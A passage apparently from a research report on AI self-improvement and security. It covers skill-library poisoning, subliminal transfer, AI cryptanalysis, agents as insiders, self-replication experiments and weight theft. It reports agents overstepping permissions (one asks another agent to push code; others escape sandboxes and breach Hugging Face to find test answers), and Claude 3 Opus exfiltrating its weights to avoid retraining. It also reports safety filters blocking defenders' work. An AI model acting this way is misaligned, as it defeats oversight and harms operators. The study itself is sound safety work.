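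Across six models and 153 programming tasks, this happened in 20.3% to 41.8% of tasks. By the end, each library held 4.9 to 9.0 times as many harmful skills as the attacker had planted. In control runs without the harmful code or its disguise, the models copied comparable features in 0.7% to 13.7% of tasks. The disguise accounted for most of the effect, but even without the disguise, DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied the harmful code in 11.1% of tasks, using what it had read as a template.

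A planted skill was among the five retrieved in 78.4% of tasks, regardless of the model. The models copied it in 25.9% to 53.3% of those tasks, so the highest overall copying rate was 41.8% (0.784 × 0.533).

The setting favoured copying. The researchers asked for a new reusable tool in every task, and they selected the 153 tasks from a set of 500 because those tasks involved programming tools like the planted ones. Over all 500, the rate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro was 25.8%. But OpenHands and Claude Code, two coding agents in practical use, gave comparable rates when they ran the same model, so the problem was not limited to one experimental agent.

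Security checks on outside contributions did little because the agent itself had written and named the harmful skill that ended up running. Checking names against a list of all the planted ones caught none of 275 copies. A code scanner flagged 85% of the copies, but it also flagged 19% of the agents' harmless skills, and a small change to the harmful code cut the scanner's detection rate to 7%.

### When an infection dies out

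Wu and colleagues next removed the planted skills after the first round and let the agents continue for five more. In each round, the agent's newly written skills replaced half of the library. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the infection still grew, and by the last round the agent was poisoning its library in 68% of tasks. Two other models also stayed infected. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had copied most readily at the start, the infection almost vanished.

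A branching process, the kind of model that epidemiologists use for disease outbreaks, helps to explain the difference. Let *m* be the average number of new copies that one copy produces in the next round. It is the product of three quantities:

*m* = *c* × *q* × φ

Here *c* is the chance that the agent copies a harmful skill after retrieving it, *q* is the number of tasks per round in which it retrieves that skill, and φ is the share of newly written skills that enter the library. Suppose an agent retrieves each harmful skill four times per round, copies it 40% of the time, and adds half of its newly written skills to the library. Then *m* = 4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

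Starting from one copy, the expected number in round *t* is *m*ᵗ. If *m* is below one, this shrinks towards zero and the infection dies out. Counting the original, the expected total over all rounds is

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

If each copy produces 0.8 new copies on average, one copy leads to an average of five in total, counting the first. The total can be much larger by bad luck, and every copy may do harm before it disappears.

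If the agent keeps everything it writes, *m* doubles to 1.6 and the infection can persist, though it may still die out if the first few copies happen to leave none of their own. If the number of new copies follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, a line starting from one copy has about a 36% chance of dying out. With eight independent copies, the chance that every line dies out is 0.36⁸, or about 0.03%. A partial clean-up therefore helps a defender much less when *m* is above one. Removing seven of the eight copies would still leave a 64% chance that the infection continues.

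DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote narrow skills for particular tasks, and in the five rounds after the removal it retrieved none of its own infected skills in 765 opportunities. Qwen3-Coder-Next wrote general helpers that kept matching new tasks. A model that copies readily is therefore dangerous in this way only if its copies are also read.

The model did badly as a forecast. The table compares the value of *m* that Wu and colleagues calculated in advance with the growth in the infection rate per round.

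| Model | Calculated *m* | Observed growth per round | After removal of the originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 7.33 | 1.15 | Doubled, to 68% |
| Devstral | 6.55 | 0.98 | Stayed about level |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.51 | 0.46 | Almost vanished |
| Gemma 4 | 4.44 | 1.04 | Rose slightly |
| MiniMax | 1.78 | 0.50 | Almost vanished |
| GPT-OSS | 1.30 | 0.87 | Halved |

All six infections should have grown, according to the calculation. The main error was in *q*, which Wu and colleagues measured by adding one infected skill at a time to the original library. In the real library, infected skills competed with each other and with the agent's other work for the same five places. The threshold at one is mathematically sound, but a developer could not have used these estimates to tell which systems were above it.

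Faster turnover also helped the infection spread. In a test with DeepSeek-V4-Pro where the planted skills stayed in the library, replacing a quarter of the other entries per round left the infection rate near its starting level. Replacing half raised it to about 53%, and replacing three quarters raised it to 60%, with the rate still rising in the last round. When a system rebuilds itself faster, its own output, good or bad, makes up more of the next version.

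### Defences against copying

The simplest defence that Wu and colleagues tested is a short note in the agent's instructions. It warns that retrieved code may contain material disguised as a requirement, and tells the agent to write only what the task needs. With this note, the rate of self-poisoning was 1.8% or lower in the main experiment and at most 6.7% in any test, which was one task out of 15 for one model. The agents completed about as many tasks as without it.

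The note has to describe the threat fairly closely to work. A general reminder to be careful left the rate at about 30%. The benchmark that worked against the poisoned agents also depended on knowing what the flaw looked like. The note still worked when the researchers reworded and rearranged the disguise, but they did not test it against an attacker who had read it and designed a skill to defeat it.

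A stricter defence quarantines everything the agent writes, so the agent cannot retrieve it until a trusted curator has signed it. This brings *q* to zero for unsigned copies, whatever the model or disguise, as long as nobody can forge or wrongly obtain a signature. It does not stop harm from the skill that an attacker originally planted. The agent must also wait for the curator before building on its own work, which makes self-improvement much slower.

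### Hidden traits in training data

A person can read an insecure instruction or a copied program, but may find nothing recognisable in contaminated training data. In subliminal learning, one model passes a trait to another through data that has no visible connection with the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment by Alex Cloud and colleagues. Cloud's team told a "teacher" model that it loved cats, for example, and had it continue lists of numbers. They threw out every answer that contained anything except numbers, and used the rest to fine-tune a "student" that had never seen the instruction. The student then often named cats as its favourite animal.

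*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) compares each student with a control trained on numbers from a model without the instruction, to rule out that training on numbers causes such a shift by itself. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that the student may acquire a related trait instead of the teacher's own.

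*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) finds that unsafe behaviour in agents can spread in a similar way to the harmless preference for cats. Students learned from records of a teacher's work after a filter had removed the visible signs of the behaviour. The remaining actions were milder than those of an ordinary model, so a student that only imitated them should have become more cautious. However, the teacher's plans were much shorter than normal, and a simple statistical test could perfectly separate its records from normal ones. A developer could therefore notice that the records were different without knowing what a student would learn from them.

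Filtering is difficult for the same reason. In *A balloon effect* (2026), the students of different teachers still differed after the values that carried a trait were fixed, because other parts of the data also carried it.

The effect is fragile in other ways. Nief and colleagues found it only with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small addition to a model's weights instead of the weights themselves. The effect was strongest when the addition was of medium size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One model named wolves in 8.9% of answers before training and in 50.4% afterwards, but in only 12.9% when the researchers left out the standard opening instructions used in training. These tests used small open models. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they trained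 through an OpenAI service whose method is not published in detail.

Researchers disagree about whether traits pass between different kinds of model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between OLMo and Qwen models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a little transfer using a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher. A Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from zero, compared with 57% to 80% for a Qwen student. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) concludes that teacher and student need not share their starting weights, training data, size or architecture, but that transfer may work in only one direction. Traits seem to pass between model families more easily through ordinary text than through numbers.

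In self-improvement, a successor often starts from the same base model as its parent and trains on its parent's output, which makes it easy for traits to pass between them. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) tracked seven traits through repeated generations of such training. The traits usually faded or held steady. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse, which might alert a developer. A trait that holds steady can still reach every later version, but without that warning sign.

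## Can defences fail because AI has become more capable?

A guarantee can stop holding even if no contamination gets in and nobody alters the safeguard, because progress in AI can make the guarantee's assumptions false. These may be assumptions about which flaws an attacker can find, as in the sandbox example, or about how much work the safeguard has to handle.

### Weaknesses in encryption

Cryptographers state their assumption about the adversary explicitly. Most schemes that protect internet traffic are secure only if nobody can solve a certain mathematical problem in a realistic amount of time. Nobody has proved that these problems are that hard. Cryptographers believe they are because experts have tried for decades to solve them and failed, but this is evidence only about the people who have tried so far and the tools they used.

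OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that tests of their unreleased models had separately led each company to flaws in cryptographic schemes used online. These flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they were there long before anyone noticed them. According to the statement, they do not immediately threaten the public or affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Those standards rely on different mathematical problems and are meant to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so outsiders cannot judge how much protection the affected schemes have lost. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to the new standards over several years, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

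Earlier findings are public and easier to assess. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that researchers developed with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and took the model about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The other works on a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, that has seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. Anthropic estimates that this attack is 200 to 1,000 times faster than the best previous one, according to Human Progress. Neither attack affects any system in use.

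Signatures let a self-improving system check that an upgrade came from an approved source. If an attacker could forge a curator's signature, an agent that quarantines unsigned skills would accept a harmful skill carrying that signature, even though it still checked every signature.

Developers can replace a weak cryptographic scheme, but not everywhere. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned on 2 December that hardware roots of trust may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, as MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports. Replacing a scheme also doesn't protect data that an adversary has already copied. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes the agency as saying that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

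The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed this problem as an inequality. Let *x* be the number of years that data must stay secret, *y* the number of years the move to a new scheme will take, and *z* the number of years until an adversary can break the old one. Some data is at risk if

*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose a laboratory's research records must stay secret for five years, and an attack on its encryption scheme will exist in six. If the laboratory takes three years to replace the scheme, an adversary who copies its traffic will eventually be able to read the records from the last two of those years while they are still sensitive. If the replacement takes six months, no records are at risk. AI progress can reduce *z*, the time until the attack exists, without the knowledge of anyone outside the company that made the discovery.

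The timing may favour defenders. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argues that AI has become good at breaking codes just as the internet is replacing its cryptographic schemes anyway. Finding attacks now could expose weak candidates before anyone depends on them and give real confidence in the rest, unless AI undermines all the hard mathematical problems these schemes rely on. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the new US standards for the replacements, though MeriTalk reports that experts consider it far short of breaking either one as used today.

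### From a known flaw to a working attack

Most attacks on computer systems exploit mistakes in software, not in mathematics. An attacker has to find a flaw and then develop an exploit, which is an input or program that uses the flaw to do something unauthorised. When Anthropic announced its AI model Mythos Preview in April 2026, it reported a large improvement in both tasks. It limited access to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software first.

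Outside evidence supports the claim about exploits more clearly than the one about finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit development, into an index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months.

Epoch AI found that public records from 21 organisations listed 262% more serious vulnerabilities in May 2026 than the 2025 baseline. But spending on finding flaws had also risen sharply, with up to $100 million in credits from Project Glasswing alone, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data whose developers had already used several AI scanners.

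AI that improves only at writing exploits can undermine a common defence, even if it finds no new vulnerabilities. By convention, researchers publish a new vulnerability 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch if one is ready sooner. Anthropic says this gives users time to update. But anyone can read a patch to open-source software as soon as it is released and work out where the flaw was, so the convention assumes that most users will update before most attackers can turn the patch into an exploit. A model that writes exploits quickly can make that assumption false. Epoch AI concludes that wide access to such models would require much faster patching.

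Completing a whole attack is harder than using a single exploit. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so the result applies to small, poorly defended networks. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that early users found people still had to direct the models and check their results.

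Newer models may have fewer of these limits. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity. The rating means that, with suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

### Agents as insiders

A company's own AI agents already work inside the systems that an outside attacker would have to break into. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write that research agents have insider-level access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models. Someone who compromised such an agent could subtly influence the development of future AI systems.

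Companies have long had defences against disloyal employees, but many of these defences depend on the insider being human. Background checks, the threat of prosecution and the limited hours in a working day do little to restrain an AI agent. An agent may also run as thousands of copies with the same flaw.

Anthropic found a gap of this kind after upgrading a model. Jason Clinton, its deputy chief information security officer, describes the case in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. An agent that investigated faults could read production logs, write documents and post in company channels, but it could not change the code in use. After the upgrade, it contacted another Claude agent over Slack on its own initiative and asked that agent, which could write code, to push a fix. Human review caught the request, as intended.

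Nobody had given the first agent new permissions. The claim that it could not change code had always depended on its not asking another agent for help. If every agent in a group can message every other and will act on requests, each effectively has the combined permissions of the whole group, so checking agents one at a time will miss what they can do together. Clinton concludes that a company should limit access and actions rather than rely on a model's instructions or on beliefs about what the model can do. Anthropic now logs every agent action and treats agents as a new type of insider threat.

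More than once in 2026, OpenAI's agents left the test environments meant to contain them. The company deactivated and encrypted an internal prototype involved in the July incident and barred its researchers from using it, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It also isolated risky workloads more strictly and expanded its monitoring, which takes roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use.

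When OpenAI announced these measures in August, Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that outsiders could not tell whether they were adequate without a full technical account of the incident. The measures turned out to be inadequate. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the company paused training again in September and set out to improve its test security further.

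The August rules also show how an unchanged procedure can become less protective as AI gets faster. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting worrying activity. Staff should then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A successor that works twice as fast can do twice as much in that hour.

### Human review as a bottleneck

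Human reviewers face a similar problem. Anthropic describes its code-review bottleneck as an instance of Amdahl's law. The law comes from computing and limits how much a process can gain when only part of it gets faster. If a share *r* of the time goes to a step that stays the same, and everything else becomes *s* times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*s*)

Suppose review takes 20% of the time needed to make a code change, and AI makes the rest of the work 10 times as fast. The whole process becomes only about 3.6 times as fast, and review takes 71% of the new total. Even if the rest of the work took no time, the process could be at most five times as fast. A company that wants to go faster then has a strong reason to shorten the review.

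Anthropic has automated much of its code review. Clinton says that several Claude agents examine each proposed change, while people review regulated or critical code and a sample of what the agents approve. The share of changes that receive substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that an automated review takes about 20 minutes on average and that engineers mark fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect. These figures suggest that the agents raise few false alarms, but they don't measure how many flaws the agents miss. Clinton argues that agents with separate, narrow tasks don't share blind spots, but that is probably too strong a claim because they are all Claude models.

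The guarantee has also changed, from "a person has read every change" to "AI agents have read every change and a person has read some of them". The new arrangement may catch more flaws than the old one, but the old one's record is not evidence that the new one works.

### An eight-week evaluation

Suppose a developer begins an eight-week safety evaluation of each AI version when it is finished, but immediately uses that version inside the company to replace the previous one. If a new version is ready every *d* weeks, each version has a completed evaluation for a fraction 1 − 8/*d* of its time in use. If *d* is eight or less, no version has a completed evaluation while it is in use.

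| Weeks to develop each version | Share of working life with a completed evaluation | Newer versions finished when the result arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 75% | 0 |
| 16 | 50% | 0 |
| 8 | 0% | 1 |
| 4 | 0% | 2 |
| 2 | 0% | 4 |

Suppose an evaluation takes eight weeks and starts when a version enters use. If development time falls from 32 weeks to 16, the developer has results for only half of each version's working life. If it falls to eight weeks, the developer has already replaced each version by the time its results arrive, even though the evaluation is as thorough as before.

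Hiring more evaluators allows more versions to be evaluated, but doesn't make each result arrive sooner. If an evaluation takes eight weeks and a new version appears every two weeks, one team working on one version at a time could evaluate only every fourth version. Four teams could evaluate every version, but four newer versions would exist by the time each result arrived.

The developer could instead wait for each result before using or building on a version. Each round would take *d* + 8 weeks. Cutting development from four weeks to two would shorten a round only from 12 weeks to 10, and a competitor that did not wait could finish five versions in those 10 weeks. Evaluators can also use AI to work faster, but a successor that can work on its own for longer may need longer tests.

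Outside reviews already arrive late. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report, for example, appeared about 16 weeks after the report's cut-off date for models.

### Adaptation lag

Defences outside the company take longer still. Adaptation lag is the delay between a new capability and the defences or rules that answer it. Even if this lag stays the same, faster progress leaves defences further behind. Anthropic reports that the length of task AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. Suppose a defence takes 12 months to build and its designers plan for the models that exist when they start. By the time it is finished, models will handle tasks about 3.3 times as long (2^(12/7)) at the older pace, or eight times as long (2^(12/4)) at the newer one. Task length is only a rough guide to attack ability, but the same arithmetic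 applies to anything that doubles at a regular interval.

In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Their main concerns included hospitals and water treatment plants.

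Sarma and colleagues warn that recursive self-improvement could produce new capabilities faster than institutions can adapt to them. They also say it is unclear how much AI is speeding up its own development, because companies don't report this systematically. Without such figures, governments may not know how far behind they are. Some proposed rules would require companies to report them.

### What AI does for defenders

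The same abilities help people who repair software. Anthropic reports that Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important systems in its first weeks. The company also estimates that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents, all of which the engineers who wrote the code had missed. However, this estimate is retrospective, and about two thirds of the bugs would still have got through.

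AI can also shorten adaptation lag. Security teams sometimes have to rewrite code across a whole company to remove a systemic flaw, which used to mean asking every department for engineers over several quarters. Clinton says Claude now carries out such migrations, involving tens of thousands of lines, in days. Intercom, an Anthropic customer, doubled how often it deployed code while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35%. This result concerns reliability rather than resistance to attack, but it shows that faster development need not mean more failures.

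Software vulnerabilities have been found faster than they have been patched. By Anthropic's public count, the company had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects by 22 May and knew of 97 patches, or about 6% (Openwall, 2026). *Project Glasswing Update* (Askayo, 2026) reports that maintainers had patched 75 of an estimated 530 disclosed vulnerabilities in the two most serious categories. Several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

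In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier found the low number of patches odd and criticised Anthropic for withholding details that would let others check its data. The number may have been low partly because the project was less than two months old, so many of the reports were recent. Maintainers have probably patched many more since then.

### Whether attack or defence gains more

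The time it takes to repair a flaw matters as much as the ability to find one. If 50 reports arrive each week and maintainers can fix 30, the backlog grows by 20 a week, however accurate the reports are. If maintainers keep up, the average number of known but unfixed flaws equals the number of reports per week times the average repair time in weeks. Askayo gives an average repair time of two weeks for serious flaws. At that rate, 50 reports a week would leave about 100 flaws open on average, and halving the repair time would reduce that to about 50.

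A patch protects users only once they install it. Suppose attackers and maintainers learn of a flaw on the same day, maintainers need two weeks to write a patch, and the slowest users take another four weeks to install it. If attackers need 10 weeks to develop an exploit, all users are protected in time. If AI reduces this to two weeks, the slowest users are exposed for four weeks. If AI also writes the patch in a day, the exposure falls to just over two weeks, and reducing it further would require faster installation. Organisations that cannot interrupt their equipment for updates, such as hospitals, therefore benefit least from faster patches.

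How fast developers create new flaws also matters. If a program stays the same, defenders can gradually remove its flaws. Mythos Preview's meagre result at curl may be an early sign of this, although it may simply have been no better than the scanners curl's developers already used. But most programs keep changing. A company that merges eight times as much code, with half as many flaws per line, still adds four times as many flaws. To add no more flaws than before, it would have to cut the number per line to an eighth.

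Defenders also need access to good models. Project Glasswing gave early access to companies such as Microsoft, Google, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*, but most organisations had to wait. Safety rules can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face's security team tried to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 events from the July attack, the models' safety filters blocked the work, according to The Record. The team had to use an open-weight model on its own machines.

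The newest model at an AI company is often the one that most needs containment, so the company may have to guard it with an older model or another copy of the same model. Early access to a new model gives defenders outside the company an advantage only until attackers have comparable models, which they could develop themselves or get by stealing the weights.

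## How could faster proliferation follow?

Capability proliferation is the spread of dangerous AI capabilities to more actors through theft, leaks, copying or independent rediscovery. It can start when a security guarantee stops holding, for example because an upgraded agent finds a way out of its sandbox, and a system or the knowledge of how to build one leaves the developer's control. Whoever obtains it can then get the system working and use it to develop a more capable one.

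Thieves who want to improve stolen software usually need programmers who understand it, but a stolen AI system that can do AI research supplies much of that expertise itself. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) warns that an escaped system might become extremely dangerous only after months or years of improving itself. An estimate of harm based on a model's abilities on the day it leaks may therefore be much too low. The recipient also has no reason to keep the developer's approval checks, and the developer can no longer patch the leaked copy.

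Some improvements don't require training. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks refining the software and instructions around a leading model. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), this raised the model's score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The best version of the software needed about 13% as much text processing as an unrefined version to reach a 25% success rate. AISI's staff are specialists, so an ordinary thief would probably do worse, unless the stolen model could do the specialists' work.

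### The second threshold

Clymer, Duan and colleagues based their paper on a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, companies, civil society and government. They define two thresholds for automated AI research. A company reaches the first when agents do most of its internal research and engineering. The second concerns what AI agents could do with few resources, and it has four parts:

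- **Speed.** The agents can improve themselves or other AI systems quickly, for instance within a year.
- **Catastrophic capability.** The improved systems could disrupt key government institutions or cause tens of millions of deaths.
- **Little compute.** The process needs less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training at the time.
- **Little human help.** It needs no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills.

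The paper describes two ways this might happen. Agents might find better algorithms, which would make them better at finding further algorithms. Or they might learn by a fixed method, such as generating their own training data, and get better at it as they learn. Clymer and colleagues call both speculative and accept that AI may never cross the threshold. They also don't propose a measurement that would show when AI has crossed it.

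The limit on compute is high. Suppose one frontier training run occupies a leading developer's whole cluster for three months. A hundred such runs would occupy it for 25 years, so only someone with a far larger cluster could finish them in one year. A thief with a cluster one hundredth the size of the developer's could supply about 4% of the compute for a single run in a year. AI could therefore cross the second threshold and still be useless to such a thief. The effect on proliferation depends on how far the actual compute requirement is below the limit.

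Nobody has published a direct measurement of that requirement. The figures on AI-led research come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which have large expert staffs and enormous computing clusters, so they are weak evidence of what a handful of people could achieve with the same models.

### Theft of model weights

Stealing weights lets an actor skip the most expensive part of building a model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that AI runs on, while a few are enough to run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

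In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but someone posted them on a public forum within about a week of the announcement. The model was small by today's standards, and Meta had already shared it with many outsiders. Leading companies guard their closed models much more carefully, so the leak shows how fast weights spread once they are out, but not how easily someone could get a closed model's weights now.

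The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is more recent evidence that AI agents can take files from an AI company. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, reports that OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, eight days after the intrusion began. The agents were looking for test answers, and Hugging Face does not have the defences of a developer protecting its most valuable model. Still, stealing weights would require similar skills, and a similar delay in detection would give the thief about a week's head start.

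In Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors*, Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, suggests that agents could release a closed model's weights to the public, which would let anyone download and run the model. The developer could not reverse the release. Barnett argues that even when a model has never left the company, it may be impossible to prove to another government that every copy is gone.

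A thief would still lack Anthropic's other resources. With a hundredth of the computing power that runs the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main internal platform, a thief could run about 300 such agents. That would be a large workforce for a criminal group, but a small one for competing with Anthropic. The thief would also lack the research records and staff that help Anthropic decide which experiments are worth running.

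### Self-proliferation

Self-proliferation occurs when an AI system copies itself to machines its developer does not control. This can happen only if the system is able to do it and something leads it to try.

AISI's benchmark RepliBench uses simplified tasks to test parts of the ability to self-replicate, such as passing a financial service's identity checks or buying time on a cloud computer. On 11 of its 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on new machines and keeping their access.

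Success on the simplified tasks does not carry over directly to real services. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded in February 2026 that models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. Even a perfect RepliBench score would not mean that a model could replicate in the real world or would attempt it unprompted, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

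Other tests measure whether a model can copy itself completely. In *SOCK* (2025), eight models succeeded on 65% of model-task combinations. This rate is not comparable with RepliBench's because SOCK counts copying a file on the same machine as the simplest kind of self-replication.

In the newer paper *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told each agent to both break into a deliberately vulnerable server on a test network and install a working copy of an AI model there, along with the software the model needs to act as an agent. The open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model instead. The table shows how often the copy worked.

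| Model | Success when it did not refuse | Success over all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |

The rapid rise among the Claude models came from better performance after they had hacked the server, not from better hacking. Opus 4 took full control of the server in all 36 of its runs but produced a working copy in only two. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 and produced a working copy in 29. This matches AISI's finding that models were weakest at the later stages, and suggests that newer models have been getting better at them.

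Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 both reached 33%, but this doesn't show that the Qwen model has caught up. It had a much smaller set of weights to move and used different agent software. Most of the rates also come from too few runs to be precise.

Air and colleagues then tested whether a copy could make further copies. Starting from a single instruction, Qwen3.6-27B spread without human intervention through a chain of three more machines, in the United States, Finland and India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. This demonstration shows that such a chain is possible, but it isn't the usual outcome. With Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19% at the first server to 9% at the second and 6% at the third. If each copy had only one attempt and the attempts were independent, a chain of three would succeed about once in a thousand tries.

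A real copy could repeatedly try to replicate, so the threshold from the earlier example of harmful skills applies here too. If a copy makes *n* attempts before defenders remove it, and each succeeds with probability *s*, it leaves an average of *n* × *s* new copies. At a success rate of 6%, 10 attempts give an average of 0.6 new copies, so the outbreak eventually dies out, while 20 attempts give 1.2, so it can keep growing.

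Neither number is available for real networks. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security expert, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He added that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network would attract attention. Air and colleagues accept much of this criticism. Their servers had none of the usual layers of defence, and the agents already knew which server to attack. They think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs.

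The same paper also gives a reason to worry that defenders may react too slowly. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 industry report it cites.

In this experiment, though, self-proliferation would not have given anyone access to a better model, because anyone can already download the Qwen models. An outbreak would still be hard to stop. To spread this way, a closed model would first have to copy its weights off the developer's servers and then find machines powerful enough to run them.

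*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, rates the evidence on autonomous replication as speculative and conflicting. It counts RepliBench as evidence that models fell short of the required ability, but in another 2025 study it considers, a model copied itself to a machine it could already access. Neither study covered the whole process under realistic conditions. The experiment by Air and colleagues linked more of the steps, but didn't include evading active defenders or paying for computing power over a long period.

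AISI has reported no spontaneous attempts by models to do this in its evaluations, but researchers have produced attempts by arranging the circumstances. In one experiment that Air and colleagues cite, Claude 3 Opus took its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. In the control condition, it did so in 0.5% of trials.

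AI agents may proliferate even without a drive for self-preservation. The agents behind the July attack were pursuing an assigned task. An agent with a task lasting months could similarly copy itself elsewhere because a shutdown would leave the task unfinished.

### Leaks of research methods

A method can be as simple as a change to how a model learns from its mistakes. It may fit in a few pages of code or in an employee's memory, so limits on large file transfers would not stop it from leaking. An intruder who controls an AI research agent could also take the methods the agent works with.

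The public evidence of such leaks is mostly indirect. OpenAI's agents took code repositories from Hugging Face, which shows that agents can steal private code, but this code was not a leading developer's research methods. Anthropic's redaction of METR's evidence suggests that the company thinks some details of its methods would be valuable to competitors.

One can measure the value of a secret method in computing power. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, using methods two months ahead of everyone else's is as useful as having about 35% more compute, because 6^(2/12) is about 1.35. If recursive self-improvement makes the compute needed fall 36-fold each year, the same two-month lead is as useful as having about 82% more. Faster progress makes each leak more valuable, though the leaked method becomes outdated sooner.

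Leaked methods mainly help actors with large clusters, because anyone using the methods still has to train a model. Leaked weights matter more to actors who could not have afforded the training. A company worried only about small criminal groups might therefore focus on protecting its weights, but one with a rival of similar size has to protect its methods just as carefully.

Stopping the spread of methods would also become harder as AI does more of the research. Barnett notes that relatively few people can advance the frontier today, so governments could in principle track them. Tracking people would be much less effective once AI systems could make the same discoveries.

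### Imitation and rediscovery

A capability can also spread without any breach. Other developers can make the same discovery themselves, work backwards from what a published model can do, or train their own model on its outputs.

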